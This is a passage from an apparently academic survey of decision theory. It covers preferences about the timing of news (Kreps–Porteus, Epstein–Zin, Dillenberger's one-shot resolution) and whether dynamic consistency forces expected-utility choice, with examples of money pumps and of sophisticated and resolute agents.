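The last section traced a liking for early news to decisions that the observer does not see. Another explanation is that agents care about when they find out, even if they can do nothing with the information. Suppose the worker who is waiting to hear about a promotion has no savings and cannot borrow. She will spend what she earns each year whatever she hears, so early news no longer helps her plan her spending. She may still want to hear early, as Ergin and Sarver point out. Others would rather wait, such as the people Pope and Selten mention who buy a lottery ticket mainly for the hope it gives them and want to keep that hope as long as possible.

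### Independence at each date

Kreps and Porteus allowed for this in 1978 by having the agent rank *temporal lotteries* instead of lotteries over prizes. A temporal lottery is a probability tree that records when each part of the uncertainty resolves. Suppose an agent has an even chance of receiving a prize in two years. A coin toss next year and a coin toss the year after give the same lottery over prizes, but they are different temporal lotteries. The uncertainty can also resolve in stages. The agent might learn next year that its chance has risen to 3/4 or fallen to 1/4, and learn a year later whether it gets the prize.

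The theory imposes independence separately at each date. Next year, the agent will rank the lotteries that remain by the expected value of some utility function v. Today, it ranks lotteries over next year's positions by the expected value of another utility function. It also expects to agree with itself, so that it ranks one position above another today if it will do so next year. Today's utility for a position must therefore be an increasing function W of the expected v in that position. If the agent has a probability πᵢ of facing lottery pᵢ next year, the whole tree is worth

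V = Σ πᵢ W(Σ pᵢ(x)v(x))

With more dates, we repeat the step, working back from the last date. If the agent also receives something along the way, W depends on that too. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) applies this criterion to problems with a series of decisions.

Let v be 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing, and let W(v) = v². If the coin is tossed next year, v will then be 1 or 0, so the tree is worth ½(1²) + ½(0²) = 1/2. If it is tossed the year after, next year's expected v is 1/2 for certain, so the tree is worth (1/2)² = 1/4. The tree with partial news is worth ½(3/4)² + ½(1/4)² = 5/16. This agent prefers early news because it spreads out next year's expected v, which raises the average of W when W is convex. A concave W makes the agent prefer late news. With W(v) = √v, the early toss is still worth 1/2 but the late one is worth about 0.71. If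 W is a straight line, timing makes no difference and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

No utility function over final payoffs can represent a preference about when uncertainty resolves. Both coin tosses give the prize with probability 1/2, so any such function assigns them the same expected utility, yet the agent prefers one of them. This preference violates *reduction*, which requires indifference between a multi-stage lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

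An observer who sees only part of the agent's choices may not notice this. If every lottery on offer resolves late, the agent with W(v) = v² ranks them by expected v, and is indifferent between an even chance of the prize and a sure smaller prize with a v of 0.5. If every lottery resolves early, it ranks them by expected v², and the sure prize must have a v of about 0.71. An observer who saw only the late lotteries and another who saw only the early ones could each find that the choices fit expected utility perfectly, yet infer different utility functions. Unlike the holidaymaker who has to buy equipment, who violates independence even when all the lotteries resolve late, this agent satisfies independence at each date and departs from expected utility only when choosing between lotteries that resolve at different dates.

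### Risk and uneven spending

Economists often use a special case from *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns* (Epstein and Zin, 1989). In the standard model of lifetime spending, an agent adds up the expected utility of each year's spending, with less weight on later years. The curvature of a single utility function then determines both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven spending from year to year. These seem to be different tastes, since someone might happily live on little this year and a lot next year but refuse a gamble between the two amounts.

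Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, write the Epstein–Zin formula as

Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β[Eₜ(Uₜ₊₁^α)]^(ρ/α)

Here cₜ is spending in year t, β is the weight on the future, and Eₜ is the expected value given what the agent knows in year t. The parameter α sets the agent's relative risk aversion, which is 1 − α. The parameter ρ sets its *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), which is high if the agent doesn't mind uneven spending. The agent prefers early resolution if and only if

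relative risk aversion > 1 / elasticity of intertemporal substitution

Suppose a worker will spend $36,000 next year, and either $16,000 or $100,000 the year after, depending on a coin toss. She can't move money between the years. The toss takes place either at the start of next year or a year later. Her β is 1/2 and her elasticity is 2, so she prefers early resolution if her risk aversion is above 1/2. The table gives the steady yearly spending she would find as good as each arrangement.

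| Relative risk aversion | Early toss | Late toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $43,400 | $44,400 |
| 1/2 | $42,250 | $42,250 |
| 2 | $36,000 | $31,700 |

The difference comes from the order in which she combines years and risks. After an early toss, she knows her spending in both years, which is as good to her as a steady $25,000 or a steady $64,000, so before the toss she faces a gamble between those two sums. With a late toss, she first finds the certainty equivalent of a gamble between $16,000 and $100,000, then combines it with next year's $36,000. The early gamble is narrower because both of its outcomes already include next year's spending, and this matters most to someone who minds risk more than uneven spending.

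With a risk aversion of 2, she would give up as much as 12% of her spending in both years to have the early toss. This share is her *timing premium*. Giving it up would leave her poorer whichever way the coin landed, and she couldn't use the news. Epstein and colleagues calculate that parameter values common in finance imply premiums of 20 to 30% of lifetime consumption.

Epstein and Zin's formula therefore separates the two tastes only partly, since setting the agent's attitudes to risk and to uneven spending also sets its attitude to timing. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, explain that standard models cannot in general combine a full separation of risk from time, indifference to timing, and consistency over time. They favour a model by Larry Selden and Ingo Stux that gives up consistency over time.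 In this model, the agent first replaces each year's risky spending with its certainty equivalent as seen today, then combines the years. Our worker would value both tosses at $31,700, but such an agent may later abandon its plans.

Several of the recursive preferences that Epstein and Zin study also violate another plausible requirement, that an agent should not choose an option if another is better for it in every state. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) describes all the recursive preferences that meet this requirement.

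### Beliefs and schedules of news

All these models take the probabilities as given. Savage's theory derives them from choices but leaves out dates. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, combine the two approaches. Their agent ranks *temporal acts*, which specify what it receives in each state and what it learns at each date. Suppose our worker may be promoted, kept in her present job or dismissed. On one schedule, she learns in March whether she has been dismissed and, if not, learns in June whether she has been promoted. On another, she learns everything in June.

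The value of a temporal act at date t is

Uₜ = uₜ(zₜ, E[Uₜ₊₁ | what the agent has learned])

where zₜ is what the agent receives at that date. The function uₜ does the work of W. The expected value now uses the agent's own probabilities, which it updates as news arrives.

The axioms adapt familiar ones to acts that unfold over time. Suppose two temporal acts differ only in what happens after the worker hears in March that she still has a job. Under the *temporal sure-thing principle*, her preference between them must not depend on what she would have received if dismissed, or on what she received before March. A temporal version of independence applies to mixtures of acts that start from the same date and the same news. Other axioms require her to rank prizes the same way in every state.

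For a single schedule of news, these axioms are enough to assign the agent probabilities and utilities, but they do not ensure that the probabilities are the same for every schedule. The worker might bet as if she had a 1/2 chance of promotion when the news is due in March, and a 1/3 chance when it is due in June. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren rule this out with two further axioms. Under the first, the schedule does not matter when the prizes don't depend on the state. Under the second, the agent compares bets on an event with lotteries of known chances in the same way on every schedule. An observer can then recover one set of beliefs from an agent that cares about timing, though the traveller who bets in dollars and spends euros would still mislead the observer.

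### All at once or bit by bit

People may also care whether news arrives all at once. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, imagines an anxious student who wants to know their exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait than receive the mark for each question separately. To isolate this attitude, he assumes the agent doesn't care when uncertainty resolves as long as it resolves in one go. He also assumes the agent evaluates a two-stage lottery by replacing each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent. He does not require the agent to satisfy independence.

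One such agent comes from Faruk Gul's theory of *disappointment aversion*, in which outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value get extra weight. If they count double and the agent values money in proportion to its amount, a chance p of winning x is worth px/(2 − p). We can apply this to Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries:

- An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,667, so the agent prefers a sure 3,000.
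- A 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 444 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 429, so the agent now prefers the chance of 4,000.

Most of their subjects made these choices. The 20% chance of 4,000 can also resolve in two rounds, with a 25% chance of getting through the first and then an 80% chance of winning the second. Getting through is worth 2,667 to the agent, and a 25% chance of 2,667 is worth only 381. The agent would rather have the same 20% chance in a single draw, which is worth 444.

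Dillenberger proves that the two patterns always go together under his assumptions. The agent always weakly prefers one-shot resolution if and only if it satisfies *negative certainty independence*. Under this axiom, if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it remains so when we mix both with a third lottery in the same proportion. Mixing can therefore remove a sure sum's advantage but can't create one. In our example, the agent is indifferent between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a sure 2,667. The axiom implies that a 20% chance of 4,000 is at least as good as a 25% chance of 2,667, which is what the two-round lottery is worth. The same step applies to every branch of any two-stage lottery.

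This attitude differs from the one Kreps and Porteus describe. The table again uses the even chance of a prize worth 1. Only the order within each column matters.

| What the agent learns next year | Kreps–Porteus agent with W(v) = v² | Disappointment-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| That its chance is now 3/4 or 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The Kreps–Porteus agent welcomes every piece of early news, while the disappointment-averse agent dislikes partial news. Gradual news can greatly reduce a lottery's value to the disappointment-averse agent. If we split the 20% chance of 4,000 into more and more equal rounds, its value to this agent falls towards 160. Dillenberger shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a suitable series of stages can bring the value of any lottery arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

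The theorem lets an observer predict a dislike of partial news from ordinary Allais-type choices, for which there is much more evidence. But the prediction depends on the two assumptions about timing, and it doesn't hold for every theory that fits those choices. In *rank-dependent utility*, the agent weights outcomes using distorted probabilities of doing at least as well as each one. Such an agent can prefer a sure 3,000 because it gives certainty extra weight. Dillenberger proves that if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, it violates negative certainty independence, so it will sometimes prefer to learn the outcome in stages.

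Rank-dependent utility can also describe anxiety about a long wait if the weights depend on the delay. An even chance of good news might get a weight of 0.5 if the news is due tomorrow, and 0.4 if it is due in a year. We can interpret the weights as how much attention the agent gives each outcome while it waits. On this account, the delay changes how the agent ranks gambles, so we cannot measure its attitude to risk without knowing the delay.

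### Anxiety and the wish to commit

Epstein (2008), in *Living with Risk*, argues that rankings of temporal lotteries can't establish that someone who pays for useless early news is anxious, or that someone who pays to delay it is savouring their hopes. If people care about how long they have to live with a risk, their preferences should change as the draw approaches.

Someone choosing between a lottery ticket and a sure prize might prefer the ticket if the draw is two months away, because she can enjoy hoping for two months, but prefer the sure prize if the draw is only one month away. Suppose the draw is two months away, and she can either take the ticket now or choose next month. If she waits, she will take the sure prize, because the draw will then be only a month away. She prefers the ticket now, so she will want to commit to it, even though waiting would keep both options open.

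Kreps and Porteus's agent never wants to commit in this way, because it values a menu as highly as the best option on it. It expects to rank the ticket and the prize next month as it does today. Epstein and colleagues conclude that anxiety cannot justify a timing premium in models of this kind, including Epstein and Zin's. To detect anxiety or savouring, an observer has to see choices among menus. Even a wish to commit is not conclusive, since people have other reasons for limiting their options.

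### What the agent knows while it waits

Pope and Selten object to the independence axiom that Kreps and Porteus apply at each date. The axiom concerns mixtures of two lotteries that resolve on the same date, with weights β and 1 − β. We would normally read β as the probability of a first draw that decides which lottery the agent gets. But this draw would have to come before the lotteries resolve, and the axiom involves only one date. Pope and Selten conclude that the weights are only coefficients in a sum, not probabilities, and that the axiom has no intuitive justification.

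One could answer that both draws take place on the same day, moments apart. This gives β a meaning, but the usual argument for independence still fails, because the agent may have waited years without knowing which lottery it would get.

Pope and Selten describe a patient with a rare nerve disease. He has a 45% chance of going blind after 50 months, a 45% chance of losing his sense of balance and a 10% chance of escaping both. He won't know which until 46 months have passed. A treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise his chance of blindness to 90%. Suppose he would slightly prefer a 90% chance of losing his balance to a 90% chance of going blind. The independence axiom then requires him to refuse the treatment, because his present prospects are an equal mixture of those two lotteries. Yet he might reasonably accept it, because he could then learn Braille and begin to come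 to terms with blindness instead of worrying about two disasters.

This is a convincing counterexample to the axiom as a general requirement of rationality. Learning Braille is a hidden action, like buying skis, so planning is again part of the explanation. Pope and Selten's point is broader, since the patient may also hate not knowing which disaster to expect.

Pope and Selten's second objection to Kreps and Porteus's theory is more mathematical. They argue that as an outcome becomes almost certain, the date of the news should matter less and less, and in the limit not at all. Suppose we value a lottery that resolves at date τ by averaging utilities z(x, τ), which may depend on the date. As the chance of x approaches 1, the lottery's value approaches z(x, τ). If the date doesn't matter in the limit, z(x, τ) must be the same for every τ, and then the date doesn't matter for any lottery. They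 conclude that the theory cannot make timing matter and also have it stop mattering as an outcome becomes certain.

The proof is correct, but Kreps and Porteus's formula does not have the form it assumes. They take the average first and then apply W, so the value of a late lottery is an average of dated utilities only if W is linear. With W(v) = v², a chance p of the prize is worth p if it resolves early and p² if it resolves late. The difference is 0.25 when p is 1/2, about 0.01 when p is 99%, and zero when the prize is certain, so the influence of the date disappears as the prize becomes certain, as Pope and Selten require. Their example of the patient is a more serious problem for the theory than this argument.

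### Taste or hidden action?

The agent with W(v) = v² seems to have a pure taste for early news. But suppose that before the draw it chooses how much effort θ to put into staying healthy, as in the last section's example. The effort costs θ²/4 and multiplies the utility of whatever it receives by θ. If its expected v is v, it chooses θ to maximise

θv − θ²/4

The agent's best choice is θ = 2v, which gives a value of v². If it learns early that it will get the prize, it chooses θ = 2 and gets 1, and if it learns early that it will get nothing, it makes no effort and gets 0. The early toss is worth 1/2. If the toss is late, the agent chooses θ = 1 and expects 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. These are the values we calculated earlier, but this agent has no taste for timing.

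Ergin and Sarver prove a general version of this result. Their agent ranks lotteries over menus and later chooses from the menu it gets. They assume independence for the lottery that determines the menu, but not for the lotteries on the menu. They also impose some continuity conditions and require that early resolution is never worse than late resolution and that adding options never makes a menu worse. Any agent that meets these conditions ranks the lotteries over menus as if it took a hidden action after learning its menu and before the remaining uncertainty resolved. The proof extends the method of supporting a convex function from below with linear functions from lotteries to menus.

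Ergin and Sarver consider Kreps and Porteus's formula restrictive because, when W is convex, it covers only hidden actions like the effort on health. Their own theory can also cover a patient learning Braille.

The hidden action may even be thinking. For example, a student has to rank two schools, A and B, and considers each equally likely to be the right one for her. The right school gives her a payoff of 1 and the wrong one 0, and working out which is right takes effort that lowers her payoff by 0.2. She has an even chance of getting the school she ranks first; otherwise she goes to school A.

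| | She gets her choice | She goes to school A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears before ranking the schools | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| She hears after ranking the schools | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.55 |

She wants to hear first so that she doesn't waste effort on a choice she won't have. If she had nothing to choose, she would not care when she learned which school she was going to, whereas an agent with W(v) = v² still would. An observer can therefore remove the later choice to distinguish a dislike of unnecessary thinking from the preferences that Kreps and Porteus describe. The difference also matters to the schools, because announcing all the results a month earlier would not help this student, but letting the students choose in turn would.

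Hidden planning can't explain some attitudes to timing, whatever action we assume is being planned. Someone who plans can always ignore early news, so planning never makes them prefer late news to early news. For the same reason, it can't explain why someone would rather hear nothing than hear part of the news, as the disappointment-averse agent does. Planning also gives no reason to want a smaller menu. A preference for early news is the only case in which an observer who sees only choices can't tell taste from planning.

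Epstein and colleagues accept that hidden planning could in principle explain a timing premium, but they want a more concrete account of what people are planning before they believe it could explain a large one. When the uncertainty is about consumption itself rather than income, early news lacks its obvious benefits. Ergin and Sarver suggest that even anticipating a particular level of consumption could count as a hidden action. If we accept that, the theorem still holds, but the difference between planning for an outcome and caring about when we hear of it depends largely on what we call an action.

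## The argument that consistent choice over time must be expected-utility choice

Most of the agents in the last section care about when they get news. An agent must rank lotteries by expected utility if it is indifferent to this timing, carries out its plans, never lets the past affect its choices, and has complete, transitive and continuous preferences. This is the strongest argument that rational choice over time reveals a utility function.

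### From consistency to independence

Let [α: P, 1−α: R] be a two-stage lottery in which a first draw gives the agent lottery P with probability α and lottery R otherwise. We assume the agent has recursive preferences, so it prefers a two-stage lottery to another that differs only in replacing one of the second-stage lotteries with a less preferred one. We also assume reduction, so the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the outcomes.

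1. Suppose the agent prefers P to Q.
2. Because its preferences are recursive, it prefers [α: P, 1−α: R] to [α: Q, 1−α: R], for any R and any α above zero.
3. By reduction, these are exactly as good as the one-stage lotteries αP + (1−α)R and αQ + (1−α)R, so it prefers αP + (1−α)R to αQ + (1−α)R.

This is the independence axiom. The same steps work if the agent is indifferent between P and Q, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then supplies the utility function.

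Uzi Segal proved this version in 1990. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, obtained a similar result for people who plan their spending over many years. They replace reduction with *ordinal dominance*. Roughly, this says that if one risky spending plan gives you a lifetime of spending at least as good as another plan does in every state, you should like it at least as much. They defend recursive preference by arguing that if two plans give you the same spending this year, and you will prefer the first plan next year whatever happens, you should choose the first plan now, because otherwise you may regret your choice next year.

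In his 1988 version of the argument, Peter Hammond showed that an agent choosing in decision trees must maximise expected utility if it satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Recursive preference contains both requirements, because it assumes that an agent choosing between P and Q ignores R, which it can no longer get, and that the agent's plans today match the choice it will make then. The argument also assumes reduction, because the agent judges each plan by its final probabilities.

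Consistency over time together with indifference to timing therefore reveals expected-utility structure. If we know that an agent has both, we can infer that its indifference curves in the probability triangle are straight and parallel without asking it any of Allais's questions. Conversely, if someone with complete, transitive and continuous preferences makes Allais's choices, at least one of the assumptions fails, and we can try to find out which. For the worker who has to decide how much to spend before she hears about her promotion, reduction fails, since early news is worth more to her.

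### A plan that the agent won't carry out

Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but switched when both chances of winning were four times smaller. Economists call this pattern the *common-ratio effect*, because the chances of winning are in the same ratio in both choices. We can put both choices into one decision tree:

```
              +-- 3/4 -- nothing
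 first draw --+
              |                +-- sure sum -- 3,000
              +-- 1/4 -- choose
                               |            +-- 4/5 -- 4,000
                               +-- gamble --+

+-- 1/5 -- nothing
```

Before the first draw, a plan to take the sure sum gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and a plan to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone with the usual preferences therefore plans to gamble. But if they get through the first draw, they must choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and they now prefer the sure sum. They change their plan even though it already allowed for everything they have learned.

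A trader can profit from this. Suppose the disappointment-averse agent from the last section now judges every plan by its final probabilities. The agent starts with a ticket that pays 3,000 if the agent gets through the first draw.

- Before the draw, the ticket is worth 429 to the agent. The trader offers to exchange it, for a fee of 10, for a ticket to the gamble. The new ticket is worth 444, so the agent accepts.
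- If the agent gets through, the gamble is worth 2,667 to it. The trader offers the original 3,000 back for a fee of 300. That leaves 2,700, so the agent accepts again.

If the agent doesn't get through, it has lost 10 and gained nothing. If it does, it has paid 310 for a sum it already had. The trader earns 85 on average and bears no risk, because the two exchanges cancel out.

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes an earlier version of the argument that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. You draw a ball at nine o'clock from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins you a prize Q. If the ball is white, you choose at 9.05 between $1 million and a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 10/11. At 8.55 you must announce what you will choose if the ball is white. Raiffa asks whether your announcement should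 depend on what Q is, and whether it should differ from your choice at 9.05. Most people would probably answer no to both. But if Q is $1 million, your announcement is a choice between Allais's options A and B, and if Q is nothing, it is a choice between C and D. Someone with the usual preferences will announce the sure sum in the first case and the lottery in the second. By 9.05 they can no longer win Q, so if they ignore it, they will make the same choice in both cases and break one of these announcements.

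Neither example shows that everyone who violates independence will lose money. Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, points out that most alternatives to expected utility are strictly speaking theories of one-off choice. They specify a single utility function for lotteries, but a theory of choice over time needs one for each date. To predict what an agent will do after the first draw, we have to add an assumption about how it treats its earlier plan.

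Economists first studied the possible assumptions in cases where tastes change. Hammond's example from 1976 is someone tempted to try an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would least like to become an addict, but she will not want to stop once she has started. A *myopic* agent plans to stop and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never starts. A *resolute* agent starts, and then stops as planned even though she would rather continue. In our tree, the three behave as follows:

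| Agent | Plan before the draw | Choice after getting through | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser who likes the sure sum | Sure sum | Sure sum | None in this tree |
| Myopic | Gamble | Sure sum | Pays the trader twice |
| Sophisticated | Sure sum | Sure sum | Will pay to lose an option |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | Refuses a sum it would take in a fresh choice |

An observer who sees only the choice after the draw can't tell the first three agents apart. Asking for their plans exposes the myopic agent, but the sophisticated agent still looks like an expected-utility maximiser. To detect it, we have to offer it a choice between the 20% chance of 4,000 and the 25% chance of 3,000 as single draws, with no choice to make later.

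### Foreseeing the change of plan

In *How to Escape Dutch Books in Dynamic Choice*, Segal (1996) discusses two ways for an agent to avoid *Dutch books*, sets of bets or trades that guarantee a loss. An agent can guard against our trader by looking ahead. The sophisticated agent works backwards through the decision tree, predicting its last choice first, and then chooses the best plan it will actually carry out. It knows it would buy back the sure sum, so it refuses the first exchange.

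Edi Karni and Zvi Safra developed a theory of this kind for risky choices, called *behavioural consistency*. Chew and Epstein apply it to saving decisions. In this theory, the agent at each date is a separate player in a game and takes the later players' choices as given. The resulting behaviour is consistent over time even though the preferences behind it are not. An observer who sees someone always keep to their plans therefore can't conclude that the person's preferences are recursive.

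The sophisticated agent can still waste money. In our tree it expects to take the sure sum, so its position before the draw is worth 429. If someone offers to remove the sure sum for a fee of 10, the agent accepts, because it will then have to gamble, which is worth 444 before the fee. Whatever happens in the draws, it ends up with 10 less than if it had refused the offer and later chosen to gamble.

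The agent may also refuse free information. Suppose it can choose either before or after it hears the result of the first draw. If it chooses before, it takes the gamble, and its position is worth 444. If it hears the result first, it takes the sure sum, and its position is worth 429, so it would pay up to about 16 not to hear the result before choosing. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that agents who violate independence will turn down free information in some situations. Blackwell's theorem implies that an expected-utility maximiser is never worse off with more informative news. Ronald Hilton in 1990, and Safra and Eyal Sulganik in 1995, showed that this does not carry over to more general preferences.

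This dislike of information is not a preference for late news, because the agent would not mind hearing the news early if it had no choice to make afterwards. Hidden planning cannot explain the dislike either, because it never makes early news unwelcome. So an observer who sees an agent pay to avoid information that could affect its choice has some evidence that the agent expects to change its plan. A resolute agent has no reason to pay, because the news would not change what it does.

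### Letting the past count

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism instead. He objects that the trader's argument assumes an agent will treat each point in the tree as the start of a new tree. This would be reasonable for an expected-utility maximiser, whose preferences between two lotteries never depend on what else might have happened, but the preferences of someone who violates independence can depend on it.

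His best-known example is a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. This preference violates independence, as your dislike of a toss between the ski trip and the beach trip did. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds her that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and after the second toss the losing child could make the same request. She can sensibly refuse because Benjamin has already had his chance.

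In Machina's view, a risk you have borne is consumed but still relevant, just as the breakfast you have eaten may still affect what you want for lunch. In our tree, an agent that gets through the first draw still takes into account the 3/4 chance of nothing that it faced. It therefore compares the same two lotteries as before, a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. It takes the gamble as planned, so the trader can sell it the first exchange but not the second.

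Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice leads to the same behaviour. His agent evaluates the whole tree at the start, chooses the best plan and regards that decision as settling what it will do later. Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent. But Machina's agent wants to gamble when the time comes, because its preferences take the past into account, whereas McClennen's may have to carry out its plan against its current preference.

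The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this difference in an objection to resolute choice. Elliott Thornley summarises it in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026. A resolute agent that carries out its plan either acts against its own preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences to match the plan. In the second case, the reply no longer defends the agent's original preferences.

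The essay replies that an agent can escape the dilemma if it has always cared about the whole course of events. Such an agent wants the same thing at every point in the tree, so it neither changes its preferences nor acts against them. This is in effect Machina's position, and it answers Gustafsson. But we can then no longer say that the agent simply prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Suppose two agents with the same preferences face this choice, one because it got through our first draw and the other because someone has just offered it the choice. The first gambles and the second takes the sure 3,000, although their prospects are identical.

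This makes Machina's agent hard to observe, because we would need to know which risks it had borne before we could interpret any of its choices. It is also unclear how far back the agent should count, since everyone has survived many risks that have nothing to do with their current choice. In the treat example, we know the earlier toss contributed fairness. We could include fairness in the outcomes, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail simply gets the treat", and independence would hold again. It is much less obvious what surviving a draw contributes to the value of 3,000.

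### The current dispute

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from Euclid's other postulates before finding that consistent geometries can do without it. The paper is correct in its main logical point, that Hammond's theorem doesn't show that an agent must satisfy independence to avoid losing money. Hammond proved that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence, but an agent that always carries out its plans can avoid losing money by giving up consequentialism.

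The author first claimed that sophisticated agents were safe from exploitation too. Thornley objected that a *money pump* is usually defined as any case in which an agent knows in advance what decisions it will face and still pays for something it could have kept for free. Our sophisticated agent meets this definition when it pays 10 to have the sure sum removed. The author accepted the correction, so both now agree that looking ahead is not enough to avoid exploitation.

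Whether to give up consequentialism is still in dispute. One commenter grants that a resolute agent can avoid money pumps but thinks the essay does little to show that we should want to be resolute. Money pumps seem bad because the agent ends up with less than it could have had. An agent that violates consequentialism also settles for less, since it takes an option that satisfies its preferences less well than another still available. This has force against McClennen's agent, but Machina could reply that the objection assumes preferences concern only the remaining options, which he denies.

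The essay's own example of a resolute agent is less convincing. It is based on *ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. If each bet multiplies its wealth by some factor, the agent acts as if it had a logarithmic utility function. If bets add or subtract fixed sums, it acts as if its utility were linear. The author infers that the agent violates independence, because its utility function changes with its circumstances. One commenter replied that an agent with fixed logarithmic utility would also bet differently in the two environments, yet it satisfies independence. The author answered that the two agents still differ when bets are additive, because the logarithmic agent remains somewhat cautious. Even if so, this shows only that the growth-maximising agent cares about how its wealth changes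 as well as about its final lottery. To violate independence, it would have to reverse its ranking of two lotteries when we mix both with the same third lottery.

In another exchange, Thornley argued that Allais's choices may be rational if winning nothing feels worse when you were almost certain to win, but that "nothing, with extra disappointment" is then a different outcome, so the choices don't violate independence. The author replied, much as kilobug did, that if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, the axiom would rule nothing out. A third participant proposed a test in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns how much it received. If people still choose as Allais predicted, disappointment can't be the reason. This test would be useful because it removes the extra disappointment, so we wouldn't need to settle whether it counts as part of the outcome,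 but nobody in the exchange knew of one having been run.

### Which contingencies does the agent plan for?

Ellsberg's choices lead to the same conflict, even though the agent doesn't know all the probabilities. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, gives the example of an investor in a company that is testing a new drug. She has good evidence that the drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, but doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. Her preferences match those in Ellsberg's three-colour urn:

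- She would rather bet on "regular" than on "good".
- She would rather bet on "good or bad" than on "regular or bad".

Now suppose the company announces that performance is not bad. In both cases she is left with a choice between "regular" and "good". If she considers only what can still happen, she must choose the same way in both cases, which contradicts one of her original preferences.

Hill replies that this is a change of plan only if the investor was planning for that announcement. She might have expected the company to report whether performance was good, publish the full results, or say nothing. Suppose she expects the company either to announce whether performance is bad or to say nothing. She may then prefer "regular" if she learns that performance isn't bad, and "good or bad" if she learns nothing. Her original preference for "good or bad" agrees with one of these later preferences,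 so it doesn't commit her to betting on "good" after the announcement. Hill concludes that we should test dynamic consistency on the tree the agent has in mind, which may not be the one the theorist drew.

This is a fair point about agents whose expectations we don't know, but an investor who knows that the company will report only whether performance is bad is a harder case. Hill assumes that she considers a set of probability measures and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. He proves that if she expects only this report, dynamic consistency restricts the set. It must include every combination of a probability it allows for "bad" and the odds it allows between "regular" and "good" once "bad" is ruled out. With such a set, she won't have Ellsberg's preferences in this example.

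The restriction is strong when combined with her evidence that "regular" has probability 1/3. If "bad" has probability 1/3, "regular" must have half of the remaining probability. If "bad" has probability 1/2, "regular" must have two thirds of the rest. Under the restriction, a set that allows both must also allow "bad" to have probability 1/2 and "regular" half of the rest, which gives "regular" a probability of 1/4. So if the investor insists on exactly 1/3, her set can contain only one probability measure, and she maximises expected utility. The original argument can therefore still work when an observer knows both what the agent expects to learn and which probability she is sure of.

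Hill would say that if such an investor still makes Ellsberg's choices, she must have a different tree in mind from the one we described. That could be true, and Hill provides a way to work out from her preferences which contingencies she envisages. But an observer who had told her exactly what the company would announce might reasonably suspect her of inconsistency instead.

Hill uses the same approach to answer the charge about free information. On his account, an agent that violates expected utility turns down information only when accepting it would interfere with other information the agent expected to receive. The information is then not free, and refusing it isn't unreasonable. This seems to do little to defend our sophisticated agent, which knows all the probabilities, expects no other news and would still pay not to hear the result of the first draw.

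### Which principle do people keep?

When Chew and Epstein wrote, they knew of no evidence that bore directly on whether to weaken recursive preference or ordinal dominance. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) has since provided some evidence on a related question, whether people who dislike ambiguity give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

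Their 157 subjects could win €10 by betting on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200 numbered cards. Sixty-six were red and the other 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportion, and odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. Subjects first chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour, possibly the same one, to bet on if it was even. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards removes the ambiguity, because the unknown numbers cancel out and exactly 67 of the 200 cards win, compared with 66 for betting on red both times.

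The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let subjects choose again. If the card was odd, the hedge no longer worked, because blue's chance of winning was now unknown, while red's was 33 in 100. A subject who dislikes ambiguity and ignores the past should switch to red, and one who sticks to plans should stay with blue. The experimenters tested consequentialism by comparing this choice with the same subject's earlier choice from a separate bag with the same proportions and no announcement.

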